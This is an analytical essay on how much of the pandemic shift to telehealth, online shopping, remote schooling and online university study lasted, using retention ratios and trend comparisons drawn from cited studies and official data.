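Both studies include 2021, when many patients were still avoiding clinics, so the current share may be lower. In Epic's records, which cover all insurers, the share for mental health was 37 percent in the third quarter of 2023. By December 2025 it was 28.2 percent, according to the American Hospital Association's *5 Key Telehealth Insights* (2026).

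The most likely explanation for the difference is that therapy is mainly conversation, while a family doctor often needs to examine the patient or take blood. The billing rules can't explain it, because about 87 percent of Medicare spending on psychiatrists and 88 percent of spending on primary care doctors goes to services they may bill remotely. Yet Kane found that 57 percent of psychiatrists held more than a fifth of their weekly visits by video, compared with around 9 percent of primary care doctors. Emergency doctors rarely treat anyone remotely, even though more than 90 percent of the spending in their field is eligible.

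If conversation is what matters, remote visits should also have lasted in other fields where doctors mostly discuss symptoms and test results. *Closing the gap*, which covers nine specialties up to 2022, supports this. Use stayed high in genetics and endocrinology as well as in mental health, but not in cardiology or dermatology. Endocrinologists, who treat diabetes and other hormone disorders, can judge much of a patient's progress from laboratory results and home glucose readings. In 2024 they billed 8.5 percent of their eligible Medicare spending as remote care, while cardiologists and kidney specialists billed just over 2 percent.

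The emergency peak did not predict these later differences well. The table compares three types of department in Epic's records, using the peaks from *Telehealth Utilization Higher Than Pre-Pandemic Levels, but Down from Pandemic Highs* (Bartelt, Piff and colleagues, 2023). The ratios are approximate because the number of health systems in the database has grown since then.

| Department | Remote share, spring 2020 | Remote share, April 2026 | Retention ratio |
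|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65.5% | 28.3% | 43% |
| Endocrinology | 55.5% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Geriatrics | 55.2% | 7.2% | 13% |

Telemedicine use peaked at almost the same level in endocrinology and geriatrics, but endocrinology kept about 50% more of it than geriatrics did. During the emergency, doctors held many appointments remotely only because they would otherwise have had to postpone them.

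Surgery partly fits the explanation. In *From Surge to Stability*, which covers July 2020 to July 2024, only about 1 percent of orthopaedic visits were remote, but the share in urology hardly changed, from 12.5 to 12.3 percent. Urologists operate, but many of their appointments may be discussions of test results or long-term symptoms, so a specialty's name only roughly indicates what its visits involve. The remote share can also differ between patients at the same clinics. In women's health departments that use Epic, 10 percent of visits by pregnant patients were remote in April 2026, compared with 5.3 percent of visits by other patients.

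Mental health still has a far higher share of remote visits than endocrinology, and the law may be part of the reason. In the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021, Congress permanently allowed Medicare patients to receive remote mental health care at home, while permission for most other remote care remained temporary. A therapist could therefore give up an office with less risk than an endocrinologist. *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location* found that roughly a quarter of the specialists it studied held 99 to 100 percent of their visits remotely in 2021. Like employers without offices, any who had given up theirs would find it expensive to return. But mental health already had the highest remote share in spring 2020, before the law passed, so the law cannot explain the whole difference.

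Many doctors prefer to see patients in person. In a 2024 survey, Kane asked doctors whose practices offered no video or telephone visits, although such visits would have been relevant to their work, why they didn't. Sixty percent cited a preference for treating patients in person, and 25 percent cited inadequate payment. Medicare was still paying for remote visits at the time, so the survey doesn't show how many practices would stop offering them if it no longer did.

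### The coverage lapse of 2025

Congress extended the temporary rules in December 2022, December 2024 and March 2025. The last extension expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not renew it in time because of a government shutdown. From 1 October to 12 November, traditional Medicare had no authority to cover most remote appointments at home. The permanent rules still covered remote mental health care, and Medicare Advantage plans, which cover about half of Medicare patients, could continue to pay for remote appointments.

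Some health systems postponed remote visits or let patients choose between coming in and paying for a remote visit themselves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *8 health systems restore telehealth access after shutdown*. The University of Michigan's *With telehealth coverage on the brink* (2026) describes letters warning patients that they might owe the entire cost.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the first 17 days of October with the previous three months. The remote share of visits fell by 24 percent among patients in traditional Medicare and by 13 percent among those in Medicare Advantage. These are relative changes, so a remote share of 5 percent in traditional Medicare would fall to 3.8 percent. If traditional Medicare would have followed the same trend as Medicare Advantage without the lapse, losing coverage accounts for the difference of 11 percentage points. That estimate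 is probably too low, because clinics that stopped offering remote visits to patients in traditional Medicare may also have stopped offering them to those in Medicare Advantage.

The 24 percent fall in remote visits during the lapse probably understates the effect of payment rules, because mental health care was mostly exempt. If mental health care made up 37 percent of remote visits and none of those stopped, other remote visits must have fallen by about 38 percent. Many people also expected Congress to restore coverage, so clinicians who continued could hope to be paid later, and Congress did eventually authorise payment for visits during the lapse. If Congress ended coverage for good, clinicians would have no such prospect, and use would probably fall further.

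The lower remote share also doesn't show what happened to the patients. Some came to the clinic instead, while others missed their appointments. PBS's *Medicare patients go without needed treatment as government shutdown disrupts telehealth* reported on patients who missed theirs, but 17 days of data on visit type cannot show how common this was.

Kyles (2026), in *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers*, suggests that the shutdown and uncertainty about the rules may explain why the yearly share of patients with at least one remote visit fell from 24.7 to 23.2 percent, a relative decline of 6 percent. The lapse itself can explain only part of this drop. It lasted 43 days, or 12 percent of the year. If remote visits were 24 percent lower throughout the lapse, the total number of remote visits for the year would fall by about 3 percent. The number of patients with at least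 one remote visit would fall by less, since many had one earlier in the year.

The law that ended the shutdown restored coverage only until 30 January 2026, as National Law Review's *Climbing Back Up the Telehealth Cliff* (2025) reported. Congress then extended coverage to 31 December 2027. The extension keeps the same rules but gives clinics almost two years to plan staff and equipment, whereas some earlier extensions lasted only a few months. Without another law, from January 2028 most patients outside mental health care would again be covered only if they live in a rural area and travel to an approved site. Mental health patients could stay at home but would need to see their clinician in person within the six months before their first remote appointment and once a year after that.

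A temporary rule can therefore create a lasting shift if lawmakers keep renewing it, and widespread use may make renewal more likely. In the first half of 2025, 4.3 million people in traditional Medicare had a remote visit, and almost 30 percent of clinicians provided at least one. Ending coverage now would take away a service these patients and clinicians have used, whereas refusing to expand it in 2019 disappointed far fewer people because hardly anyone had used it.

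### Payment rates and the French case

Use also depends on how much insurers pay. Payment parity laws in some American states require insurers to pay the same for a remote visit as for one in person. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, a review of studies on these laws, includes data from community health centres, where the share of visits held remotely peaked at 61 percent in April 2020. A year later it was 42 percent in states with parity and 29 percent in states without it. If both groups started near zero and had the same peak, the retention ratio would be 69 percent with parity and 48 percent without it.

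States that passed payment parity laws may have been more favourable to telemedicine anyway. Other results in the review are weaker. In medical records from early 2023, the remote share of visits was only 2.5 percentage points higher with parity, and studies of hospitals and emergency departments found no association between parity and whether they had telemedicine. Equal payment seems to help where remote visits are already practical.

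When the pandemic began, France's national health insurance had already paid for video consultations since 2018, in cities as well as rural areas. *Medication Dispensing Patterns Following Teleconsultations in France* cites a survey in which 66.5 percent of general practitioners said they had increased their use of teleconsultation since COVID-19. Coverage alone had evidently not led these doctors to use it as much as they later did. But France also relaxed some conditions in 2020, so even there the pandemic was not the only change. The survey also does not measure how many consultations are now remote.

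Among the doctors who prescribed medicines after French teleconsultations, general practitioners, psychiatrists and paediatricians stood out. The paediatric consultations were mostly for acute conditions. In the United States, only 2.8 percent of paediatric primary care visits in Epic's records were remote in April 2026. The two datasets measure different things, but they suggest that the American ranking of specialties may not apply everywhere.

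### Whether remote visits added to the total

Congress has hesitated to make the rules permanent partly because making appointments easier to get could lead patients to have more of them, which would raise costs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the extension to the end of 2027 would cost $3.8 billion. The cost of keeping the rules is easier to defend if remote visits mostly replace in-person visits.

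Lee and colleagues tested this by comparing visits in each specialty before the pandemic with visits from January 2021 to June 2024. Total visits, remote and in person, fell by 14 percent in the specialties that used telemedicine least, 17 percent in the middle group and 18 percent in mental health. Part of the decline across all three groups probably reflects people leaving traditional Medicare for private plans. After adjusting for differences between counties, the researchers still found that visits had fallen 9 percent more in mental health than in the specialties that used telemedicine least.

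Telemedicine did not necessarily reduce visits. A shortage of therapists could have limited the number of appointments, whether remote or in person, and patients may have returned to eye doctors and orthopaedic surgeons for treatment they had postponed. But the result makes it unlikely that telemedicine caused a large increase in visits. McBain and colleagues found that mental health claims per patient were only 4 percent higher in 2021–2023 than before the pandemic, even though the remote share had grown twentyfold. Spending on these patients rose more, from $71,109 to $87,792 a month per 10,000 people, or 23 percent, although the paper's discussion section gives an increase of 11 percent.

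Earlier studies that compared regions or health systems found small increases in visits where telemedicine was more common. Mafi and colleagues also compared regions, and estimated that those with high use had 2.4 percent fewer visits and 0.5 percent lower spending than they would have had with low use, though neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error for visits runs from an 8.1 percent decrease to a 3.6 percent increase, which makes a surge unlikely. For spending, it runs from a 13.1 percent decrease to a 13.9 percent increase, so an increase large enough to matter to Congress remains possible. Mafi and colleagues left mental health visits out of the main comparison because trends in these visits already differed between high-use and low-use regions before the pandemic.

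## Online shopping: the return to trend

Americans could already legally order books and clothes online before 2020, and most had done so. Online shopping still surged during the pandemic, because lockdowns closed many shops and the risk of infection made people avoid the rest. When the shops reopened, customers could easily go back, whereas an employer that had given up its offices would have had to rent new ones. Over the next few years, the online share of spending returned roughly to its earlier trend.

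### Card payments in 47 economies

The broadest evidence comes from Alcedo and colleagues, who used all Mastercard credit and debit card payments from January 2018 to April 2023 in 47 economies where the company had more than a fifth of the card market. They counted a payment as online if the card was not present, which includes telephone and mail orders. They then calculated online spending as a share of all Mastercard spending. For each economy, they fitted a straight line to the monthly online shares from 2018 and 2019 and extended it to 2023.

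At the peak, the online share of spending was on average 57 percent above its 2019 level. In April 2023 it was still 16 percent higher than before the pandemic, but the trend alone would have raised it by about 15 percent. The difference is about 1 percent of the pre-pandemic share, which would be 0.2 percentage points in an economy where 20 percent of spending had been online.

Alcedo and colleagues also calculated a global average that gives more weight to economies with more card spending. In that average, the gap above the trend fell from 3.1 percentage points at the peak to 0.6 in April 2023, a retention ratio of about 19 percent. Their figures for all types of spending imply that the trend was rising by about 1.9 points a year, so the lead time was about four months.

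The fraction of the peak gap that survived may be even smaller than a fifth. The researchers defined each economy's peak as the month with the most new COVID-19 cases, usually in early 2022, when many lockdowns were over. If the online share was further above trend in spring 2020, the true peak gap was larger and a smaller fraction of it survived. The peak share also exaggerates how much people took up online shopping. In Brazil, online spending fell at the start of the pandemic, but its share rose because total spending fell more.

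### Why the surge faded

Alcedo and colleagues compared monthly changes in the online share with Google's data on how much time people spent at home. For each percentage point that time at home rose, the gap above the trend grew by 0.4 to 0.5 points. When people went out again, the gap shrank in the same proportion.

Government transfers strengthened the effect by giving households money that, during a lockdown, they could spend mostly online. Each additional point of time at home raised the online gap by an estimated 0.44 points in a country without pandemic support, and by about 0.57 points in one where support equaled 20 percent of GDP. Support had no clear effect on its own. This suggests that restrictions on movement drove the surge and transfers amplified it, although the comparison covers only 43 countries and other differences between them could explain the result.

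The surge might have lasted if it had taught many people to shop online. But the share of active customers who had ever bought online and the share of active firms that had ever sold online both kept rising while the online share of spending fell from its peak, so a lack of experience probably hadn't held online shopping back. This is weak evidence, because a person who has bought online once counts as experienced from then on. But the statistical link between these measures and online spending also changed from one version of the analysis to another.

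JPMorganChase's analysis of card payments by 13.1 million Americans gives better evidence of how much experience people had with online shopping. Only 5 percent had bought no general goods online in 2019, and only 11 percent had ordered no restaurant food online. These people could learn something new during lockdowns, but most others already knew what online shopping was like and had decided how much of it they wanted. Buying groceries online was less common, and 39 percent had not done it that year.

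New online customers also didn't necessarily move most of their spending online. At the Brazilian pet-supplies retailer, customers whom the pandemic had pushed online kept more of their spending in stores than voluntary adopters did.

### The exceptions

Online shopping stayed above its trend for some goods, including groceries and medicines. The table shows selected sectors from the Mastercard data. Alcedo and colleagues do not give the trend at each sector's peak, so each retention ratio is a range, calculated with the 2019 average as the lowest possible trend and the April 2023 trend as the highest.

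| Sector | Online share, 2019 | Peak | April 2023 | Gap to trend, April 2023 | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug stores | 10.3% | 19.4% | 16.8% | +5.4 points | 60–67% |
| Food stores | 4.9% | 9.7% | 8.3% | +1.3 points | 27–48% |
| Electrical appliances | 45.7% | 78.5% | 59.2% | +4.2 points | 13–18% |
| Clothing stores | 22.7% | 78.0% | 35.1% | +5.7 points | 10–12% |
| Restaurants and bars | 7.3% | 32.6% | 16.3% | −0.2 points | about −1% |

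Clothing and drug stores ended up about equally far above their trends, but drug stores kept most of their jump while clothing stores lost nearly all of theirs. This would fit the learning explanation, since many customers had probably never ordered medicines or groceries online before, and a first order could teach them something. Restaurants do not fit it, because they also started from a low online share but lost their entire gain relative to the trend.

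Some of the gaps reflect the trend line more than shoppers' behavior. Hotels took 38.7 percent of their card payments online in 2019 and 52.7 percent in April 2023, yet they were 9.7 points below trend, because the line fitted to 2018 and 2019 had reached 62.4 percent. Two years of fast growth had probably made that line too steep.

Falling trends cause the opposite problem. Norway's online share was 6 percent lower in April 2023 than in January 2020, but it was above trend by 29 percent of its January 2020 level because the trend had fallen even further. The evidence for a lasting shift is stronger in Bahrain, Croatia and Slovenia, where online shares were 42 to 79 percent higher than before the pandemic and exceeded the trend by about 50 to 60 percent of the pre-pandemic level.

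The exceptions also changed quickly. Using data up to September 2021, Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022) reported in *Pandemic's E-commerce Surge Proves Less Persistent, More Varied* that countries such as Brazil were still above trend and that gains were more persistent in sectors such as restaurants and department stores. By April 2023, all three were below trend.

In the same article, the researchers reported that online shopping had grown more in economies where it was already common, such as Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom. The lasting shift was no larger there. In April 2023, Singapore and Canada were almost exactly on trend and the United Kingdom was only slightly above it. Online shopping has a weaker network effect than India's mobile wallet, because a shopper gains little when a neighbour orders online.

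### American figures up to 2026

JPMorganChase, by contrast, had seen a potentially longer-term change in how people in the United States shop. In August 2021, its customers were still spending 83 percent more online on groceries than in February 2020, 90 percent more on restaurants and 51 percent more on general goods.

The figures were correct, but they compared dollar spending with its level in a fixed month before the pandemic, and by 2021 Americans were spending more on everything. JPMorganChase noted that total consumer spending in the second quarter of 2021 was 24 percent higher than two years earlier. Over the same period, the online share of retail sales rose from 10.3 to 14.6 percent, according to the US Census Bureau series *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, published on FRED. Together, these figures imply that online sales grew by about 76 percent. If the online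 share had stayed on its 2018–2019 trend, online sales would still have grown by about 50 percent.

The study also ended before the online share returned to trend. In the third quarter of 2021, the official share was still 1.8 points above that trend, or 38 percent of the peak gap. The gap fell to about 0.9 points by the second quarter of 2023 and closed in early 2025. Alcedo and colleagues concluded from official data that the American share was already back on trend in 2023. According to the later figures, it was moving back toward trend, as they found, but reached it about two years later than they concluded.

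Online shopping's share of retail sales first regained its spring 2020 peak of 16.3 percent in the second quarter of 2025. The 2020 surge came from households moving purchases online, not making them early, although Marketplace Pulse's *E-Commerce Finally Returns to Its COVID Peak* describes it as borrowed growth. A household that ordered its groceries online in April 2020 still needed groceries in April 2022 and bought more of them in a shop.

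Two years is a short period for fitting a trend, so the next table shows whether a longer one changes the result. It extends three straight-line trends to the first quarter of 2026, when the actual share was 16.9 percent.

| Years used for the trend | Growth of the trend (points a year) | Predicted share | Remaining gap (points) | Retention ratio | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0.98 | 17.1% | −0.2 | −3% | −2 months |
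| 2015–2019 | 0.86 | 16.3% | +0.6 | 13% | 9 months |
| 2010–2019 | 0.68 | 14.7% | +2.2 | 40% | 39 months |

The ten-year line fits badly because online shopping was growing faster at the end of the decade than at the beginning. By the last quarter of 2019 the share was already 0.8 points above the line, so the pandemic cannot have caused that part of the large lasting shift the line seems to show. A curved trend leads to the opposite conclusion. The share grew by about 10 percent a year between 2010 and 2019, and at that rate it would have reached 20 percent by early 2026, three points above its actual level.

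The two-year line has the advantage of using the most recent growth rate, but it is based on only eight quarterly figures. Even if those figures scatter randomly around a straight trend, the 95 percent range for early 2026 runs from about 15 to 19 percent. The American data therefore cannot rule out a lasting shift of about one percentage point, but they make a permanent jump of five years or more very unlikely, because none of the lines implies a lead of even four years.

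*Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports an online share of 17.1 percent for the second quarter of 2026, again close to the two-year trend. Amazon moved its Prime Day sale into June that year (Practical Ecommerce, 2026), which may have shifted some sales from the third quarter into the second.

PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts the online share of retail sales at nearly 18 percent in the third quarter of 2026. But the Census Bureau had revised its retail estimates on 28 September, according to its *Monthly Retail Trade* page. Online sales rose 10.4 percent over the year and all retail sales rose 5.6 percent, so the revised share a year earlier must have been about 17 percent, compared with 16.4 percent in the old series. Much of the apparent jump therefore comes from the revision, and a fair comparison would need a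 trend fitted to the revised figures for earlier years.

### How companies acted on the surge

Official figures show that the online share of American shopping rose by 5.1 points between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, about as much as in the previous six years. A McKinsey chart popularised the larger claim in 2020 that online shopping had grown by ten years in three months, but the share had risen by 7.1 points over the previous ten years. The claim also described only the jump. A company that used it as a forecast had to assume that the share would stay as far ahead of its old path after the shops reopened.

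Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for running online shops, made that assumption. Its sales grew by 86 percent in 2020 and 57 percent in 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2022). During 2021 it tried to double its engineering staff, according to The Logic, and by the end of that year it had more than 10,000 employees (Axios, 2022). On 26 July 2022 it announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce.

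Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in a letter that the company had bet that the online share of spending would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years" (Fortune, 2022). In other words, he had expected the whole diffusion curve to move left and stay there. On the 2018–2019 trend, a five-year lead would have meant an online share of about 18.3 percent in the second quarter of 2022, and a ten-year lead about 23.2 percent. The actual share was 14.2 percent, less than a year ahead of the trend.

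At its peak in the second quarter of 2020, the online share was 4.8 points above a trend that grew by just under a point a year, which put it about five years ahead. Lütke's mistake was to expect a retention ratio of 100 percent. In a passage of the letter quoted by BetaKit, he acknowledged that the share was returning to roughly where pre-pandemic data would have put it.

Expanding in 2020 may have been a sensible decision despite the layoffs. Lütke argued that Shopify had to grow if there was even a chance that the jump would last, and a company too small for a real boom can lose customers for good. Whether expanding was sensible depends on how likely a lasting jump seemed at the time and how much it would cost to shrink again. Amazon faced the same choice on a much larger scale. It added 427,300 employees in ten months, according to Marketplace Pulse, and later made large cuts.

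Meta, which sells advertising to many online retailers, expected even more. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees on 9 November 2022 that he had greatly increased investment because he believed the surge in online activity would be a permanent acceleration. Its workforce had grown from about 45,000 at the end of 2019 to about 87,000, and the company was now cutting more than 11,000 jobs. Zuckerberg also blamed the economic downturn, stronger competition and the loss of data for targeting advertisements, so the end of the online shopping surge explains only part of the layoffs.

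From its low point in the second quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2026, the American online share grew by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, slightly more slowly than before the pandemic. A permanent acceleration would have made the share grow faster, as well as reach each level sooner. If it had started from its 2020 peak and grown twice as fast as in 2018 and 2019, it would have passed 27 percent by early 2026.

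## Remote schooling and online courses

American schools returned to the classroom much faster than shoppers returned to stores, which took several years. Virtually every school in the country switched to remote teaching in spring 2020 (Fahle, Kane and colleagues, 2023, *School District and Community Factors Associated With Learning Loss*). In January 2021, 43 percent of public-school pupils in fourth grade (aged nine or ten) and 48 percent in eighth grade (thirteen or fourteen) were still learning only remotely, according to IES's *Highlights from the 2021 NAEP Monthly School Survey*. By May the shares had fallen to 24 and 30 percent. In December NCES (2021), the statistics agency of the US Department of Education, reported that 99 percent of pupils in both grades were attending full-time in person. Universities kept far more of their online teaching than schools did.

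### Pupils who still learn online

Just over 600,000 American pupils attended fully virtual public schools in 2024–25, according to Chalkbeat, an education news outlet. That is about 1 in 80, twice the share before the pandemic. If nearly every pupil was learning remotely at the peak, the retention ratio (the share of the increase that lasted) is below 1 percent.

As with home working, the lead time looks very different. *Virtual School Hit the Mainstream 5 Years Ago* (Coffey, 2025) reports that the number of virtual public schools grew from 478 in 2013 to 691 in 2019–20. If pupil numbers had been growing at the same pace, they would have taken about 11 years to double. They doubled in about five, which puts virtual schooling roughly six years ahead of its trend. The estimate is rough because schools differ in size.

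The pandemic may not have caused the whole increase. More states now let families spend public money on alternatives to their local school, and most fully virtual pupils attend charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The count is also uncertain. Federal data show 1 percent of Indiana's pupils in virtual schools in autumn 2024, while Chalkbeat's analysis of state data found about 3 percent.

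Growth may also be ending. Joshua Goodman, an economist at Boston University, told Coffey that enrolment had levelled off because the families suited to virtual schools had already found them. Enrolment at Georgia Cyber Academy rose only from 9,762 to 9,966 in the latest year. Massachusetts had 1,184 virtual pupils, about twice as many as in 2018, but the state caps the number at 1,200, so its enrolment does not measure full demand.

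### How much pupils learned

Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic*, used test scores from 2.1 million pupils in about 10,000 schools. They first estimated how much pupils with given characteristics and earlier scores had progressed between autumn 2017 and autumn 2019. They then calculated

loss = expected progress, 2019 to 2021 − actual progress, 2019 to 2021

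and compared schools that had spent different parts of the 2020–21 school year in remote teaching. In maths, pupils at low-poverty schools that were remote all year lost 0.20 standard deviations more than pupils at similar schools that stayed open. At high-poverty schools the difference was 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A pupil in the middle who falls by 0.36 drops below about 64 percent of the others.) Hybrid teaching, which mixed days at school with days at home, cost 0.03 and 0.15 standard deviations.

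Pupils at schools that were never remote in 2020–21 also fell short of expectations, by about 0.17 standard deviations. All schools had closed in spring 2020, and the pandemic disrupted children's lives in other ways. Comparing schools leaves out this common loss (the missing intercept problem again), so it measures the loss from an additional year of remote teaching, not the total loss from the pandemic.

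School districts that stayed remote may have differed in other ways, such as local infection rates or job losses. *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (Jack, Halloran and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares districts in the same commuting zone, an area whose residents share a labour market. Across 11 states, the share of pupils who passed state tests fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English between 2019 and 2021. The fall was 13.4 points smaller in maths and 8.3 smaller in English where schools offered in-person teaching all year than where they were fully virtual. These estimates are based on what districts offered, and some pupils stayed at home even when their school was open, so the effect of actually attending may have been larger.

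Remote teaching explains only part of the losses. Fahle and colleagues examined about 7,800 districts and also found larger losses where schools had stayed remote or hybrid for longer, but no single factor explained much. Losses were also related to broadband access, trust in institutions and how far the pandemic had disrupted local life. Donald (2026) reports in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds* that American scores had been falling since 2013. A simple comparison of 2019 with 2022 therefore overstates the pandemic's effect by including part of an older decline. Goldhaber and colleagues largely avoid that error by using recent progress as their baseline.

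Lichand, Doria and colleagues (2022), in *The impacts of remote learning in secondary education during the pandemic*, analysed quarterly tests in São Paulo State, Brazil. Scores at the end of 2020 were 0.65 standard deviations higher than a year earlier, but this is a badly misleading measure of how well pupils did at home. In 2020 they took the tests remotely, on a simplified curriculum, and had two days instead of a couple of hours. Many struggling pupils had also stopped taking part.

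The state's schools had taught in person for nearly all of the first quarter of 2020, however, and the first-quarter test was already remote and simplified. The researchers could therefore compare progress within each year:

effect = (fourth quarter − first quarter, 2020) − (fourth quarter − first quarter, 2019)

Pupils in remote schooling learned only about 27.5 percent of what they would have learned in class, a loss of 0.32 standard deviations. The share with no maths or Portuguese grades on record, used as a sign that pupils might drop out, rose by 6.2 percentage points from 1.7 percent.

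### Was emergency teaching a fair test?

Supporters of online education can argue that pandemic lessons were improvised, and that courses designed for the internet would have worked better. Teachers had only weeks to prepare, and many pupils lacked a quiet room or a good connection. If the supporters are right, people may have learned to avoid online education because the version they tried was unusually poor.

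In Brazil, classroom teaching still had a clear advantage after nearly eight months of remote lessons. Some municipalities let high schools reopen in the last quarter of 2020, and test scores there rose by 20 percent relative to the control group. Unfamiliarity with remote teaching may explain part of the gap, since losses were larger in schools that had no earlier experience with online activities. But if it had been the main problem, remote lessons should have caught up as teachers and pupils adapted.

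Schools built to teach online have also performed poorly. Coffey cites a survey of 228 full-time virtual schools in which 65.1 percent of pupils graduated within four years, compared with 86.5 percent nationally. Education Week (2021) reported that only 37 percent of virtual schools run by for-profit companies and 51 percent of those run by districts had an acceptable rating from their state.

These figures are not a fair comparison either, because virtual schools attract an unusual mix of pupils. Some have been bullied, are ill or have already failed elsewhere. Michigan Virtual's *Michigan's K-12 Virtual Learning Effectiveness Report 2024-25* found that pupils passed 73 percent of their virtual courses at schools with a general programme but only 54 percent at alternative schools, which often serve pupils who have struggled. But Education Week's figures show that full-time virtual schools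 enrol relatively few children who have special needs (6.7 percent, against 13.1 percent nationally) or are still learning English (2.5 against 9.6 percent), which should raise their average results. Several studies from before the pandemic nevertheless found that pupils made much less progress in virtual charter schools.

Poor preparation probably explains part of the pandemic losses, but most children seem to learn less online even when the school has had years to prepare. One reason may be a lack of supervision. Robin Lake, who directs an education research centre, told Coffey that virtual schooling often requires a parent to oversee it, and that few families can do that. Enrolment by age fits this explanation, since only 0.8 percent of pupils in grades 1 to 8 attend fully virtual public schools, compared with 1.6 percent of high-school pupils, and the share is far higher among university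 students.

A bad first impression cannot be the whole reason schools went back to the classroom, because enrolment in virtual schools doubled. It should have fallen if the pandemic had put families off online schooling in general. Being forced to try it seems to have confirmed for most families that they preferred the classroom, while a small minority found that online schooling suited them better.

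### Equipment that outlasts remote lessons

Schools kept some capacity to teach remotely after they stopped doing it every day. In December 2021, when 99 percent of the surveyed pupils were back in class, about a third of public schools still offered remote teaching to at least some pupils. According to Coffey, most districts now ask pupils to log on from home on snow days instead of cancelling classes entirely. Ordinary schools also teach parts of some courses online, and a few bring in a teacher by video.

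Such uses can continue even if they would never have justified the purchase, because schools paid the set-up cost during the emergency. When laptops wear out, schools will probably decide whether to replace them based more on everyday classroom use than on snow days. They face the same choice sooner with software subscriptions. Coffey writes that districts have had to decide which products to keep as federal pandemic aid runs out. What districts replace with their own money is therefore better evidence of a lasting shift than the number of devices they owned in 2021.

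Schools can use this capacity for part-time online courses. In Michigan, 484 of 540 local school districts reported some virtual learning in 2024–25, and about half of all virtual enrolments came from schools with part-time options. According to Coffey, 11 percent of the state's public-school pupils have taken at least one virtual course. The national count of fully virtual pupils understates how much online teaching remains, because it leaves out pupils who take one online course and spend the rest of the week in class.

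### Distance enrolment at universities

American universities and colleges report each autumn how many of their students take all, some or none of their courses at a distance, which now almost always means online. The table combines the 2013, 2020, 2022 and 2024 editions of NCES's *Number and percentage of students enrolled in degree-granting postsecondary institutions*. The figures for autumn 2024 come from PNPI's *Distance Learners Factsheet* (2026) and *Fall 2024 IPEDS Data Profile of US Higher Ed Online Education*, an analysis by the educational technology newsletter On EdTech. The trend is a straight line through the 2012 and 2019 figures.

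| Autumn | All courses at a distance | Some | None | All or some | Trend for all or some | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 73.6% | 26.4% | 26.4% | 0 |
| 2019 | 17.6% | 19.7% | 62.8% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 0 |
| 2020 | 46.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 74.7% | 38.8% | 35.9 |
| 2021 | 30.3% | 29.7% | 39.9% | 60.1% | 40.3% | 19.7 |
| 2022 | 26.4% | 27.9% | 45.8% | 54.2% | 41.9% | 12.3 |
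| 2023 | 26.1% | 28.0% | 45.9% | 54.1% | 43.5% | 10.7 |
| 2024 | 26.5% | 28.2% | 45.2% | 54.7% | 45.0% | 9.7 |

In 2024 the retention ratio was 27 percent and the lead time was about six years. If the trend had continued at the faster pace of 2018 to 2019, those figures would be 22 percent and four years. Total enrolment was about the same in 2024 as in 2019, so it can't explain why the number of students taking at least one online course rose from 7.3 to 10.9 million.

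On EdTech describes the change in online study as a permanent upward shift, and points out that students' poor experience of improvised video lectures did not slow its growth, as many people had expected it would. *Online Enrollments Have Found a New Equilibrium* uses a count of everyone who enrols at any time during the year. On that measure, 65.6 percent of students took at least one online course in the latest year, and the share had moved by no more than 0.4 points in three years. The full-year count is higher than the autumn one because it includes people who start at other times, as On EdTech's *2024-25 IPEDS 12-Month Data* explains.

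Before the pandemic, the autumn share was rising by about 1.6 points a year, but since 2022 it has hardly risen. Its lead over the pre-pandemic trend has therefore shrunk from 12.3 to 9.7 points in two years. If the share stays where it is, the trend will catch up around the end of 2030, and the pandemic will have brought online study forward without raising its long-term level. The lead could last if growth resumes, or if growth would have slowed by now even without the pandemic.

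The national average also combines very different trends across types of institution. The next table shows the share of students who take all their courses at a distance, with a separate 2012–2019 trend for each type.

| Type of institution | 2012 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Trend for 2023 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public two-year colleges | 9.9% | 15.0% | 40.7% | 29.7% | 17.9% | +11.8 |
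| Public four-year universities | 7.1% | 12.3% | 23.2% | 19.4% | 15.3% | +4.1 |
| Private non-profit | 11.8% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 |
| For-profit | 51.0% | 62.8% | 64.7% | 64.9% | 69.5% | −4.6 |

The rise in fully online study has lasted at public institutions, especially two-year colleges, but private non-profit institutions are back on trend and for-profit ones are below it. Some two-year colleges have become four-year institutions in the official statistics by adding a few bachelor's degrees, so the first two rows don't fully separate the two types. Online study gained most where it had been relatively rare, possibly because private universities had already recruited many of the students who wanted to study from home. India's mobile wallet, by contrast, gained most where it was already common.

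The share of graduate students studying entirely online is also close to its earlier trend. It was 40.5 percent in autumn 2024, compared with 40.1 percent on the trend. The undergraduate share was 23.8 percent, which is 6.5 points above trend and a level the trend would have reached about 13 years later.

Enrolment does not measure whether students learn as much online or prefer it. A college that built an online version of a course in 2020 can offer it again cheaply, and a student who needs the course may take it online because no classroom version fits around a job. To separate preference from supply, researchers would need to see which version students choose when a course is offered both ways.

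### Voluntary online courses

People mostly take courses on platforms such as Coursera and edX by choice, and many register without finishing. A return to trend is easy to miss because these platforms often publicise the total number of people who have ever registered, which keeps growing even if everyone who joined during a lockdown has left.

Suppose a platform has 40 million registered learners and normally gains 10 million a year. In a crisis year it gains 30 million, then returns to 10 million a year. Three years after the crisis year, it has 100 million registered learners instead of 80 million, so it appears to be two years ahead. But annual registrations are no higher than before the crisis, and the extra 20 million people may not have opened a course after the crisis year.

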